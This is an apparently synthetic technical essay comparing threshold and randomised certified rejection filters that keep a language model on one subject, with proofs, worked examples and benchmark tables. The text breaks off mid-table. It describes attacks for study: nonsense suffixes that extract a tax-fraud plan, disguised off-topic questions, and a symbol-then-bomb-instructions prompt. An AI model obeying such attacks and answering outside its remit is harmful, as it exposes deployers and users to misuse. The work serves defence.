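# Randomised versus deterministic certified rejection rules for out-of-distribution detection

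## What is being rejected, and what a certificate promises

Certified rejection is a method for keeping a language model to one subject. A deployer places a filter behind a general model, and the filter either passes each proposed answer to the user or drops it. The certificate is a proof that the filtered system will produce any given off-topic answer with at most a stated probability, however the user words the request. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea as domain certification. Its example is a chatbot that a health service offers for simple medical questions. The chatbot declines when a user asks for help with tax fraud, but begins a five-point plan when the user asks again with a string of meaningless symbols at the end. The filter must then pass or drop that text.

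One way to decide whether to reject an answer is to compute a score for it and reject it if the score is above a fixed limit, as Emde and colleagues do in their algorithm, VALID. Another is to accept the answer with a probability that falls as the score rises, as in a rule that Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak devised in 2023 to keep copyrighted text out of model output. In discussing future work, Emde and colleagues say that a probabilistic rule like this would give bounds identical to theirs and might classify out-of-domain text better, but they did not pursue the idea. The remaining questions are whether the bounds are identical, whether the probabilistic rule separates in-domain from out-of-domain text better, and what a deployer would give up by switching.

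### The probability of a whole answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y of N tokens is the product of these:

L(y|x) = l(y₁|x) × l(y₂|y₁, x) × … × l(y_N|y₁ … y_N₋₁, x)

L is the proposal model, the general model that proposes answers, and l denotes its next-token probabilities. A four-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 has probability 0.009, the product of these. To sample an answer, the system draws a token at random according to l, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end-of-text marker. The same prompt can therefore yield a different answer each time.

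The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ and can be perfectly ordinary. A tiny probability therefore doesn't show that a text is off-topic, and a very small bound on a long answer may be no tighter than the probability the unfiltered model already gives it.

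The filter gets round the first difficulty by comparing two models. The second one, the guide model G, learns only from in-domain text, and it scores the answer alone. The likelihood ratio is

r = L(y|x) / G(y),

that is, how many times more probable the answer is under the proposal model than under the guide. Ordinary medical prose is fairly probable under both models, so r stays modest. A fluent plan for tax fraud is easy going for the general model and very improbable under a guide that has seen nothing but medicine, so r is large.

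In an artificial example from Emde and colleagues, the proposal model assigns probability 0.1 to every token of two answers, while the guide assigns 0.05 to each token of the in-domain answer and 0.01 to each token of the off-topic one. The ratios per token are 2 and 10, with base-2 logs of 1 and about 3.3. Over ten tokens, the total ratios are 1,024 and ten billion. But an in-domain answer of 34 tokens would have a higher total ratio than the ten-token off-topic answer, so VALID sets its limit on the log ratio per token.

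### Out of domain, out of distribution

The literature abbreviates both phrases to OOD, though they mean different things. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, follow earlier work in defining out-of-distribution detection as telling two probability distributions apart. The learner sees samples from the first distribution only, and at test time it must say which distribution each item in a mixture of both came from. They prove that no learner can succeed in general, even when the two distributions never overlap. Their positive results need further assumptions, such as a minimum distance between the two.

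Whether an answer is "out of domain" depends on its subject, and the deployer decides which subjects count. Emde and colleagues divide all possible answers into a target domain, a forbidden set F, and a remainder that is off-topic but not worth guarding against. For a medical chatbot, an answer that repeats "The sky is blue" three times belongs in the remainder, since it is harmless and nobody would attack the system to get it. Instructions for tax fraud belong in F. A love poem could arguably go in either set, because it is harmless but users may ask for a great many of them at the deployer's expense.

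The ratio r measures how much an answer differs from the guide model's training text, not whether the answer's subject is in the domain. Sound medical advice in heavy slang is in the domain but may still get a high ratio. How well the filter follows the boundary the deployer intended depends on how well the guide's training text represents the domain.

Filters also differ in what they inspect. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, describe existing topical filters as classifying either the prompt or the finished response. Their own monitor labels each token as the model writes it. Inspecting the prompt saves computation because it can stop a request before the large model runs, and small specialised filters do it fairly well. In *Fence* (2026), a specially trained one-billion-parameter model scored above GPT-5.2 at spotting off-topic queries in a test set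 of 200. But the attacker writes the prompt and can keep rewriting it until the filter misclassifies it.

VALID checks the answer without giving the guide the prompt, so once the answer y is fixed, rewording the request cannot change G(y). The drawback is that the check lacks the context of the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax-advice chatbot that replies "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The same reply might also be accepted when someone asks how often to shower. They address this by training the proposal model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

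### Atomic and domain certificates

Write M for the whole system, proposal model and filter together. An atomic certificate for one particular answer y is a number ε(y) such that

M(y|x) ≤ ε(y) for every prompt x.

A domain certificate is a single number that serves for the whole forbidden set:

M(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F.

The best domain certificate that a set of atomic certificates supports is the largest atomic certificate over F. Ideally ε(y) is small for forbidden answers and large for in-domain ones, where a tight bound would hinder the model. Every model has the trivial certificate ε = 1, and Emde and colleagues know of no tighter certificate for an unfiltered general model.

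A certificate is valuable mainly because it holds "for every prompt". If testers try 1,000 attacks and 990 fail, the defence's 99 per cent success rate describes those prompts and perhaps similar ones, but the next attack may be unlike any of them. A certificate covers every string that anyone could type, including nonsense suffixes and attacks that nobody has yet invented, because the bound depends on G(y).

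The domain certificate is narrower than its name suggests, because it limits the chance of each forbidden answer separately and does not directly limit the chance of giving any forbidden answer at all. That overall chance is at most the sum of ε(y) over F, but F contains exponentially many strings, and Emde and colleagues accept that the sum is intractable. Nobody can list F either, so they take the largest ε(y) over a finite test set of off-topic answers.

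They give the example of a deployer who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one out-of-domain response from the test set per year, and they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests a second is about 3.2 × 10⁸ a year, so this ε allows any one answer about 0.3 times a year. If the test set holds 1,000 answers, it allows about 300 such responses a year in total. A deployer who wants to limit the total to one would have to divide ε by the size of the set.

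### False rejections, true rejections and Youden's J

A filter that drops every answer has a perfect certificate but is useless, so a filter's evaluation must include how well it separates in-domain from out-of-domain answers as well as how tight its certified bound is. The false rejection rate is the share of in-domain answers that the filter drops, and the true rejection rate is the share of out-of-domain answers that it drops.

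Take 100 answers of each kind and three possible limits on the log ratio per token.

| Limit (bits per token) | In-domain answers dropped | Out-of-domain answers dropped | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 95 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 85 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 0.59 |

Raising the limit rejects fewer in-domain answers, but also fewer out-of-domain ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true rejection rate against the false rejection rate for every possible limit. Youden's J is the true rejection rate minus the false rejection rate, which is the height of a point on the curve above the diagonal. A filter that ignores the text and rejects every answer with the same probability lies on the diagonal, where J is 0. Perfect separation gives a J of 1. In this made-up example, the limit of 4 bits gives the highest J.

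On their medical data, Emde and colleagues found that J was highest, at 0.98, with a limit of 5.35, which gave a true rejection rate of 0.99 and a false rejection rate of 0.01. J weights missed rejections and false rejections equally, so a service with a million honest users and a handful of attackers might well prefer a different limit.

The same measures apply to a randomised filter. An answer that it drops with probability 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a rejection, and each of the two rates is an average of these probabilities.

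### How often models answer off-topic requests

A guarantee would add little if models already kept to their subject. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and ran each model under all of them. The off-topic requests were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions, asked first in plain form and then in disguise. For the disguised form, a language model rewrote each question to look like part of the assistant's job while keeping its content. The table gives some of their English results in per cent. Its last column treats a refusal as a rejection and gives the share of disguised questions refused minus the share of in-domain questions refused.

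| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | J, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 0.62 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 0.04 |

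A measured success rate may not hold when the wording of the questions changes. Qwen scored above 99 per cent on the plain questions but only 29 per cent when they were reworded. The two models at the top of the table did well under both conditions, but Lei and colleagues disguised a request further and got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside their remit.

Better instructions help, though unevenly. When the researchers appended a reminder to attend to the system prompt, Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4 to 85 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 97 to 57 per cent.

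These models date from 2025, and the exact levels have surely changed since. More recent evidence is anecdotal. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that a user got the restaurant chain's assistant to answer coding questions before the company fixed it. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports that the clothing retailer Gap's website chatbot answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and that the software firm Glean's chatbot gave advice on how much vodka to buy for a party.

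Such stories cannot show how often the failure occurs, and the harm is often slight. CX Foundation calls the Chipotle affair a minor embarrassment at most. The case for a certificate is strongest where an off-topic answer does serious harm, as with regulated advice or a large computing bill.

### Where randomness enters

A comparison of "randomised" and "deterministic" rules invites confusion, since a certified system can contain chance in more than one place.

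The proposal model samples its answers whichever filter is used, so a certificate is a statement about probabilities. Even with a fixed threshold, a user who sends the same prompt twice may get an answer once and a refusal once, because the model can propose a different text each time.

Chance can also enter when someone estimates a quantity that is impractical to compute exactly. The exact probability that VALID returns a given answer depends on how often the filter rejects proposals for that prompt, and there are too many possible proposals to calculate that rate exactly. Emde and colleagues suggest sampling proposals, counting the rejections and attaching a confidence interval. If the filter rejects 100 of 1,000 proposals, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 8 to 12 per cent. A figure based on this estimate holds only with the stated confidence, whereas VALID's upper bound doesn't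 need the estimate and holds without that qualification.

Both rules decide whether to accept an answer after the model has proposed it and the filter has computed its ratio r exactly. Let c, the cap, be the largest ratio that the deployer permits. The hard-threshold rule accepts the answer if and only if r is at most c. The randomised rule accepts it with probability min(1, c/r). Both therefore accept every answer whose ratio is at or below the cap. If the ratio is twice the cap, the hard-threshold rule always rejects the answer, while the randomised rule accepts it half the time.

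## The hard threshold and the proof of its bound

VALID, short for Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal, applies the hard-threshold rule to whole answers. The deployer first chooses k, the permitted log ratio in bits per token, and T, the attempt limit. Given a prompt x, the proposal model L generates a complete answer y of N tokens. The filter computes log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)), and the user receives the answer if this log ratio is at most kN. Otherwise the system discards the answer and L generates another from the same prompt. After T rejections the system returns "Abstained".

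With k = 2, the limit is 20 bits for each of the two ten-token answers in the artificial example that Emde and colleagues use. L gives each answer a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The guide gives the in-domain answer a probability of about 10⁻¹³, so the log ratio is 10 bits and the filter passes it. The guide gives the off-topic answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the log ratio is 33.2 bits and the filter drops it.

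### Why the guide never sees the prompt

VALID adapts a method from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), where the reference is a "safe" model trained without access to the copyrighted work. The safe model does read the prompt, however. Vyas, Kakade and Barak consider a user who types "print the following text:" and then pastes in the work, which even the safe model will reproduce with high probability. The guarantee still holds, but it limits the system only to some multiple of a probability that is already close to one. They find this reasonable for copyright, and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

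It would be much less reasonable for a topic filter. Suppose the guide scored G(y|x) instead of G(y). The bound on an answer would then depend on the prompt, and a bound that held for every prompt would have to use the largest value of G(y|x) over all prompts. A guide trained only on medical text might be bad at following instructions, but it would be very hard to prove that no string of tokens leads it to predict y. Scoring the answer alone avoids this problem, because G(y) is a single number that anyone with the guide can compute.

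The attacker still has indirect influence, because the prompt affects which answer L writes. Emde and colleagues imagine a prompt that tells L to repeat a string of symbols and then explain how to build a bomb. The symbols might raise the probability the guide gives to whatever follows them. The certificate would still hold, because the symbols are part of y and G(y) takes them into account, but it could be looser than for the instructions alone. They reply that the attacker learns only whether an answer passed, and that a guide with no bomb-making text in its training data is extremely unlikely to give coherent instructions a high probability. This expectation about the guide is plausible but unproven. A test set of ordinary off-topic answers contains no such strings, so a domain certificate computed on that set doesn't cover them.

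### The proof

Theorem 1 of Emde and colleagues gives the atomic certificate. For every prompt x and every answer y of N tokens,

M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The system can return y at the first attempt, or the second, and so on up to attempt T. It stops at the first acceptance, so these cases exclude one another and their probabilities add:

The probability M(y|x) is the sum, over attempts t = 1, …, T, of P(attempts 1 to t−1 all fail) × P(L proposes y) × P(the filter accepts y).

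The first factor is a probability, so it is at most 1. The second is L(y|x) at every attempt, because L starts afresh each time. The third is either 0 or 1, because the rule is deterministic. If it is 0, the system never returns y and any bound holds. If it is 1, then y has passed the test:

log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, and therefore L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

So each of the T terms is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and adding them gives the theorem. The prompt no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for all prompts at once.

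The last step is why a filter can give a guarantee against attacks that nobody has seen. The filter accepts an answer only if L was at most 2^(kN) times as likely to propose it as the guide. With k = 2 and one attempt, the off-topic answer above has a certificate of 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. The in-domain answer has a certificate of about 10⁻⁷, which is a thousand times the probability that L gives it, so the bound does not restrict it.

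The proof requires the guide's G(y) only to be positive and not to depend on x. The guide need not model the domain well, and the values of G over all possible answers need not sum to one. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom in one variant, replacing the guide's probability with a classifier's score for the whole answer. The scale of such a score means nothing by itself, since multiplying every score by 1,000 and dividing the cap by 1,000 changes neither the filter's decisions nor the bounds. A low score on a forbidden answer is useful only if in-domain answers score much higher, so that the deployer can keep the cap low without rejecting them.

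The proof has a stricter requirement for L, which is that the L(y|x) in the ratio must be the probability with which the system actually samples y. Deployers often change a model's temperature, which controls how predictable its choice of tokens is, and this changes L(y|x). Emde and colleagues use a temperature of 0.2 for L in a toy task about sorting characters and 1 in their other experiments. If a system sampled at 0.2 but calculated the ratio at 1, an accepted answer could be far more probable than the cap allows.

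### The exact probability, and the number of attempts

The proof replaces the chance of reaching attempt t by 1. Keeping the true value gives an exact formula. Let φ be the probability that the filter rejects a fresh proposal for the prompt x, which is one minus the acceptance rate ν. The system reaches attempt t with probability φ^(t−1). For any answer that the filter accepts,

M(y|x) = L(y|x) × (1 + φ + … + φ^(T−1)) = L(y|x) × (1 − φ^T)/(1 − φ).

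For any answer that the filter rejects, M(y|x) is 0. The system abstains with probability φ^T. (The lemma as printed in the paper gives the acceptance condition as L(y|x) ≤ kG(y), but this is a slip, and its proof uses the correct cap of 2^(kN)G(y).)

The same fraction, (1 − φ^T)/(1 − φ), is the expected number of attempts. Each attempt takes place only if all the earlier ones failed, so the expected number is again 1 + φ + … + φ^(T−1). The probability of returning an acceptable answer is therefore the probability of proposing it once, times the average number of tries. If φ is 1, the fraction is undefined and the number of attempts is simply T. With T = 5, the formulas give:

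| Rejection probability φ | Expected attempts | Chance of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 59% |

For an ordinary medical question with φ = 0.1, allowing five attempts makes an acceptable answer only 1.11 times as likely as under L, so the theorem's factor of 5 is loose here. But the multiplier approaches 5 when the filter rejects nearly everything L proposes, as it should on off-topic prompts, so a bound that holds for every prompt must keep the full factor.

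### Why the limit grows with length

If each token's probability under L is *a* times its probability under G, the log ratio for an N-token answer is N log₂ *a*, which grows linearly with length. The table compares, in bits, a fixed limit of 20 on the whole answer with VALID's limit at k = 2 for the two kinds of text in the example.

| Tokens | In-domain log ratio | Off-topic log ratio | Fixed limit | Limit of 2 per token |
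|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 16.6 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 33.2 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 132.9 | 20 | 80 |

The fixed limit accepts the five-token off-topic answer and rejects the 40-token in-domain one. The per-token limit classifies all six answers correctly. Dividing the log ratio by N compares the geometric means of the token probabilities under the two models, so the same per-token limit applies to long and short answers. Real text is less regular than these examples, and a single odd word can shift the average considerably in a short answer. Emde and colleagues suggest that a limit polynomial in N might classify better than a linear one. The proof would still hold, because it works for any limit that depends on the answer and not on the prompt.

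The price is a cap that grows exponentially with length. Whether the certificate tightens or loosens for longer answers depends on how fast G(y) shrinks in the meantime. Write ḡ for the geometric mean of the guide's token probabilities. Then

log₂ of the bound = N × (k + log₂ ḡ) + log₂ T.

If k + log₂ ḡ is negative, each extra token tightens the bound. For the off-topic text, ḡ is 0.01 and log₂ ḡ is −6.64, so with k = 2 each token lowers the bound by 4.64 bits. The certificate is about 10⁻¹⁴ at ten tokens and 10⁻²⁸ at twenty. If ḡ were 0.25, the two terms would cancel and the bound would be T at any length, which is no restriction. With a higher ḡ, the bound would grow with every token.

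Repetitive text can have a ḡ as high as that. In a collection of newsgroup posts, Emde and colleagues found strings that repeat one place name over and over, and both models gave these strings the highest probabilities. For that collection, they report the 99.99th percentile of likelihood instead of the maximum because, they argue, the strings are meaningless and don't indicate misuse. This is fair if the deployer has left such strings out of the forbidden set. But the substitution matters because a domain certificate is a maximum, so a single answer can determine it.

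### From a target ε to k and T

A deployer will usually start from the risk that is tolerable and work back to the settings. Emde and colleagues put this as an equation over a test set of forbidden answers:

max { kN + log₂ T + log₂ G(y) } = log₂ ε.

For a given T, k can be at most (log₂ ε − log₂ T − log₂ G(y))/N for each answer y in the set, so the deployer must take the smallest of these values. Here are three invented answers with ε = 10⁻⁹, so log₂ ε ≈ −29.9 bits.

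| Tokens | Guide's probability per token | Largest k, T = 1 | Largest k, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 3.42 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 2.57 | 2.37 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 4.90 | 4.84 |

The second answer sets the threshold, so k is 2.57 with one attempt and 2.37 with five. The 40-token answer alone would have allowed a k almost twice as large. Short forbidden answers to which the guide assigns moderate probability tend to set the threshold for the whole system, and the deployer then has to check how many in-domain answers the filter rejects at that k. In the medical experiment, the filter rejected 15 per cent of them with one attempt and an ε of 10⁻⁵.

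The equation has two unknowns, k and T, so it doesn't determine either one alone. A larger T gives in-domain requests more attempts, but it forces k down, which makes each attempt less likely to succeed. Zhang and colleagues advise making T as large as the permitted delay allows, because they found that it had little effect on the tightness of the bound. This seems right for small T, since ten attempts loosen a certificate by a factor of ten, which is little when the certificates have dozens of zeros.

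But the benefit is also limited. With k above 2, five attempts roughly halved the false rejection rate in the medical experiment. If every in-domain prompt had the same rejection probability of 0.1, five attempts would have cut false rejections to one in 100,000. The rejections therefore probably cluster on certain prompts, for which the filter drops nearly everything L proposes. As the temperature approaches zero, L proposes the same text every time, so further attempts loosen the bound without reducing false rejections.

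### One forbidden answer, or any of them

At ten requests a second, an ε of 10⁻⁹ for each answer can allow far more than one response a year from a whole test set. The off-topic answers in the medical experiment come from SQuAD, a large set of general-knowledge questions. Zhang and colleagues followed the same filtering steps and had 5,800 answers left. To guarantee at most one response a year from a set of that size, ε would have to be about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which would reduce the k allowed for the 12-token answer in the table above from 2.57 to 1.66.

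Dividing by the size of the set is needlessly pessimistic, however, because only the worst answer has a certificate as large as ε. For a finite test set, the deployer can add up the certificates instead. At k = 2.57, the three invented answers have certificates of about 10⁻⁹, 5 × 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻³⁷, and the total is barely more than the first. So 10⁻⁹ might be adequate for the test set after all, depending on how many answers have certificates close to the maximum. A domain certificate does not include that number.

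Nobody can add up the certificates one by one for the real forbidden set, but with a constant threshold there is a way round this. Suppose that k is the limit in bits for the whole answer, so that the cap is 2^k at any length. Then M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^k × G(y) for each y, and adding over the forbidden set F gives

M(F|x) ≤ T × 2^k × G(F).

G(F) is the probability that the guide, writing by itself, produces something forbidden. Vyas and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for their own setting by the same summation. The deployer can estimate G(F) without a list, by sampling texts from the guide and counting the forbidden ones. This requires G to be a true probability distribution, so a classifier's score won't work.

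A finite sample limits how small we can show G(F) to be. If a million texts sampled from the guide contain nothing forbidden, the 95 per cent upper limit on G(F) is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. With one attempt and a cap of 2²⁰, the bound is then about 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A cap of 2¹⁰ lowers the bound to about 0.003, but the in-domain text in the example uses up ten bits in ten tokens, so the filter would reject anything longer.

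With a length-normalised threshold, the sum can become vacuous even when the guide is good, because each answer has its own factor of 2^(kN) and no common cap can be taken outside the sum. Suppose forbidden text can continue in 30 ways at every token and the guide gives each a probability of 0.01. There are then about 6 × 10¹⁴ forbidden answers of ten tokens. At k = 2, each has a certificate of about 10⁻¹⁴, so the certificates add up to about 6. The total grows by a factor of 1.2 with each further token, reaching about 1,500 at 40 tokens. Under a constant limit of 20 bits, it would be about 10⁻¹⁵ at that length.

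The large total reflects a possible failure, not just a loose bound. Suppose a prompt makes L choose evenly among the 30 continuations. Each token then has a probability of 1/30, the log ratio is 1.74 bits per token, and the filter accepts everything L writes. The system gives a forbidden answer every time, yet no single ten-token answer has a probability above 10⁻¹⁴. Real models don't spread their choices so evenly over off-topic text, but a user can always ask for unusual wording. A system can therefore have a tiny domain certificate and still have a high chance of replying off-topic. This seems a more serious limitation than the ones the paper discusses at length.

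Other work bounds the total probability of forbidden answers, but its guarantee doesn't cover every prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) derives rigorous lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's output for one given prompt is harmful, since exact calculation is intractable here too. Plain sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero because a well-trained model rarely produces harmful outputs, so the method steers generation towards them. *BEAVER* (2025) explores the tree of possible token sequences for a prompt and maintains valid bounds throughout, with no sampling error. Either method could bound the probability that the model gives any forbidden answer to a prompt the deployer has thought of. VALID also covers prompts that nobody has thought of, but it bounds the probability of only one answer at a time.

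### What the guide can miss

Emde and colleagues start from an ideal guide, an oracle that gives probability zero to everything forbidden. With such a guide, every forbidden answer would have a certificate of zero. The actual guide is a small model trained on limited text, and they acknowledge how it differs from the oracle.

It lacks the context of the question, as the "Once a year" example showed. Training L to name the subject in its answer means relying partly on L again, and L reads the prompt, so a user could ask it for a three-word reply. The tests provide little evidence about such replies because Zhang and colleagues excluded answers shorter than ten tokens as ambiguous. "10 million people every year", for example, could be about geography or the prevalence of a disease. They argue that modern models are wordy enough for this not to matter, but removing short answers and medical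 topics cut SQuAD from 98,200 items to 5,800. They still consider the missing context an open problem, because their improved guides also score the answer alone.

The guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Emde and colleagues accept this, and accept that VALID can therefore stop a model from answering on other subjects but can't make its answers on its own subject true. They reply that the guide only has to separate the domain from everything else, not do the task itself, and that a small model may be good enough for that. In the medical experiment, the guide has 184 million parameters and L has 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues are less confident. They argue that a guide trained from scratch on scarce data may rely on style and vocabulary, and they found that such guides were worse than an untuned pretrained model at distinguishing false medical explanations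 from true ones. That test is a little unfair to VALID, because a false medical claim is still within the medical domain.

The theorem holds even if the guide is weak. If the guide gives a forbidden answer too much probability, the certificate for that answer is looser, and anyone who computes G(y) can see this. If it gives good medical advice too little probability, the filter rejects the advice. The danger is that the test set omits forbidden answers to which the guide gives high probability, which would make the published ε too small.

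## The randomised rule and the proof of the same bound

VALID's hard threshold comes from a copyright filter that Vyas and colleagues published in two versions, one with a fixed limit and one that accepts at random. The proof for the randomised version also works for VALID with one step changed.

### Near access-freeness

The copyright filter is meant to let a generator learn from protected works without reproducing any of them. For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model whose training data did not contain C. In the strictest form of the definition, a generator p is k-near access-free if

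p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y|x)

for every prompt x, every output y and every work C. This is what it means for p to stay within k bits of a model that never saw the work. With k = 10, the generator is at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to write any given text. For a long passage, such a factor hardly matters. If the safe model would write a page of a novel by accident with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the generator writes it with probability at most about 10⁻⁹⁷.

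Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much compute. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two and train a model on each half. If each work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. They also mention training a single safe model on a small, carefully checked collection, which is closer to VALID, whose guide was trained only on in-domain text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses the definition in the same way, with one safe model trained on permissively licensed text and a more capable "risky" model.

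The inequality limits the generator's probabilities only from above. Differential privacy, a related guarantee for personal data, also limits them from below when it applies to a model's outputs. A filter that never outputs certain texts would break a lower limit by cutting their probability to zero, but near access-freeness permits such a filter. Vyas and colleagues point out that a system can also achieve near access-freeness without the added noise that differentially private methods often need. Near access-freeness therefore gives no reason to prefer a randomised filter, and they proposed one for a different reason.

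Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can be near access-free and still let users copy training data word for word. In one construction, the user recovers a few bits of the data with each of a series of prompts. In another, a single prompt that describes a work's ideas without using its protected wording retrieves the whole work. The second construction doesn't carry over to VALID, because VALID's guide ignores the prompt. But repeated requests are still a problem for VALID, because the inequality covers only one prompt at a time.

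### CP-k and smooth-CP-k

A direct way to satisfy the definition is to give each text the smallest probability that any of the safe models gives it, then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. For whole texts, rescaling requires a sum over everything the models could write. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) describes rejection sampling as the way to avoid computing this sum.

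In the version with a fixed limit, CP-k, the generator p proposes a text y and the filter computes log₂(p(y|x)/q(y|x)) for each safe model q. If none of these log ratios exceeds k, the system outputs y. Otherwise p proposes again, for as long as it takes. The other version, smooth-CP-k, changes only the decision. It outputs y with probability

min(1, 2^k × q(y|x)/p(y|x)),

using whichever safe model gives the smallest value.

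Vyas and colleagues introduce the smooth version because CP-k is discontinuous. Suppose that k = 10 and a text has probability 10⁻¹² under the safe model, so that CP-k accepts it only if its probability under p is at most 1.024 × 10⁻⁹. CP-k then always accepts the text if that probability is 1.02 × 10⁻⁹ and never accepts it if it is 1.03 × 10⁻⁹, whereas the smooth version still accepts it 99.4 per cent of the time at 1.03 × 10⁻⁹. Vyas and colleagues call the discontinuity only "potentially undesirable" and add that the smooth version has a slightly better efficiency bound.

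### The proof for VALID

If the guide is the only reference model and the cap is VALID's c = 2^(kN), the smooth rule becomes the randomised rule, which accepts an answer with probability min(1, c/r).

Take a single attempt. The system returns y if L proposes it and the filter then accepts it, which happens with probability

L(y|x) × min(1, c × G(y)/L(y|x)) = min(L(y|x), c × G(y)) ≤ c × G(y).

For an answer above the cap, L(y|x) cancels. If a prompt makes L twice as likely to propose the answer, the filter is half as likely to accept it, so the product of the two probabilities stays at c × G(y).

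For T attempts, the argument starts from the same sum as VALID's proof, and only one step changes. Emde and colleagues could treat acceptance and rejection as separate cases, because under the hard threshold the filter accepts y with probability 0 or 1. Under the randomised rule this probability can lie anywhere between, so the proof instead bounds its product with L(y|x), which is the single-attempt probability and is at most c × G(y). Adding the T terms gives

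M(y|x) ≤ T × c × G(y) = T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

This is exactly VALID's certificate, so the remark about identical bounds was correct. The certificate's consequences for the forbidden set as a whole are also the same.

The randomised rule keeps VALID's conditions on G(y) and L(y|x) and adds one requirement, that each attempt use a fresh random number the user can neither choose nor predict. An attacker who controlled that number could make the filter accept any answer that has positive probability under the guide.

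The exact output probability also has a simple form. If φ is the chance that an attempt fails, then

M(y|x) = min(L(y|x), c × G(y)) × (1 − φ^T)/(1 − φ).

The two rules share an upper bound but treat answers above the cap differently. For a given prompt, the hard threshold never returns such an answer. The randomised rule rarely does, but it still can if both models give the answer some probability.

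The attempt limit matters for both rules. Vyas and colleagues let their algorithms repeat until they accept something, which divides the single-attempt probability by the acceptance rate ν. That rate depends on the prompt, and if it falls to one in a million, the bound becomes a million times looser. A limit of T attempts replaces the factor 1/ν with T. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) limits CP-k in a similar way. The hard rule gets 64 attempts, and if they all fail, the system outputs a text from the safe model. The bound is then (64c + 1) times the safe model's probability for the text, with the extra 1 covering the fallback. A randomised rule would have the same bound, since each of its attempts also contributes at most c times that probability.

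### A threshold with a random bonus

Likelihood ratios for whole answers can be astronomically large, so a program would apply the randomised rule in logarithms. It would draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and accept the answer if

log₂ r ≤ kN + log₂(1/u).

The randomised rule is the hard-threshold rule with a random bonus added to the limit. The bonus exceeds s bits with probability 2^(−s), so an answer ten bits over the limit passes about one time in a thousand. The average bonus is 1.44 bits, regardless of the answer's length.

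In the artificial example with k = 2, the ten-token off-topic answer has a log ratio of 33.2 bits, which is 13.2 bits over the limit of 20, so the randomised rule accepts it about once in 9,500 times. L proposes it with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so the system returns it with probability about 10⁻¹⁴, which is the answer's certificate.

Speculative decoding, which speeds up language models by having a small model draft tokens and a large model check them, had already used the same arithmetic. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) includes an optional "lenience" setting ℓ between 0 and 1. With this setting, the system accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/(ℓq)), where q is the token's probability under the small model and p is its probability under the large one. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the probability of drafting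 and accepting the token as min(q, p/ℓ), which is min(L, cG) with the cap c = 1/ℓ.

After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model favours more than the draft model does. Replacements therefore can't push any token's probability above the limit, which is 1/ℓ times its probability under the large model. With ℓ = 0.1 that factor is 10, and in one calculation the speed-up rises from 2.5 times to 5 times.

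The same scheme could in principle replace VALID's attempts. L would draft each token, and the guide would check it with a cap of 2^k. Multiplying the limits for N tokens gives 2^(kN) × G(y) for the whole answer, which is VALID's certificate for a single attempt, and the system would never abstain. But every replacement would be a token to which the guide assigns a higher probability than L does, and the guide isn't given the question.

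### Four possible answers

To see how the rules differ, suppose L can give only four answers to a certain prompt. A, B and D are in the domain and C is not. The cap is 2 and there is one attempt.

| Answer | L | G | Ratio r | Certificate | Hard rule returns it | Randomised rule accepts it | Randomised rule returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
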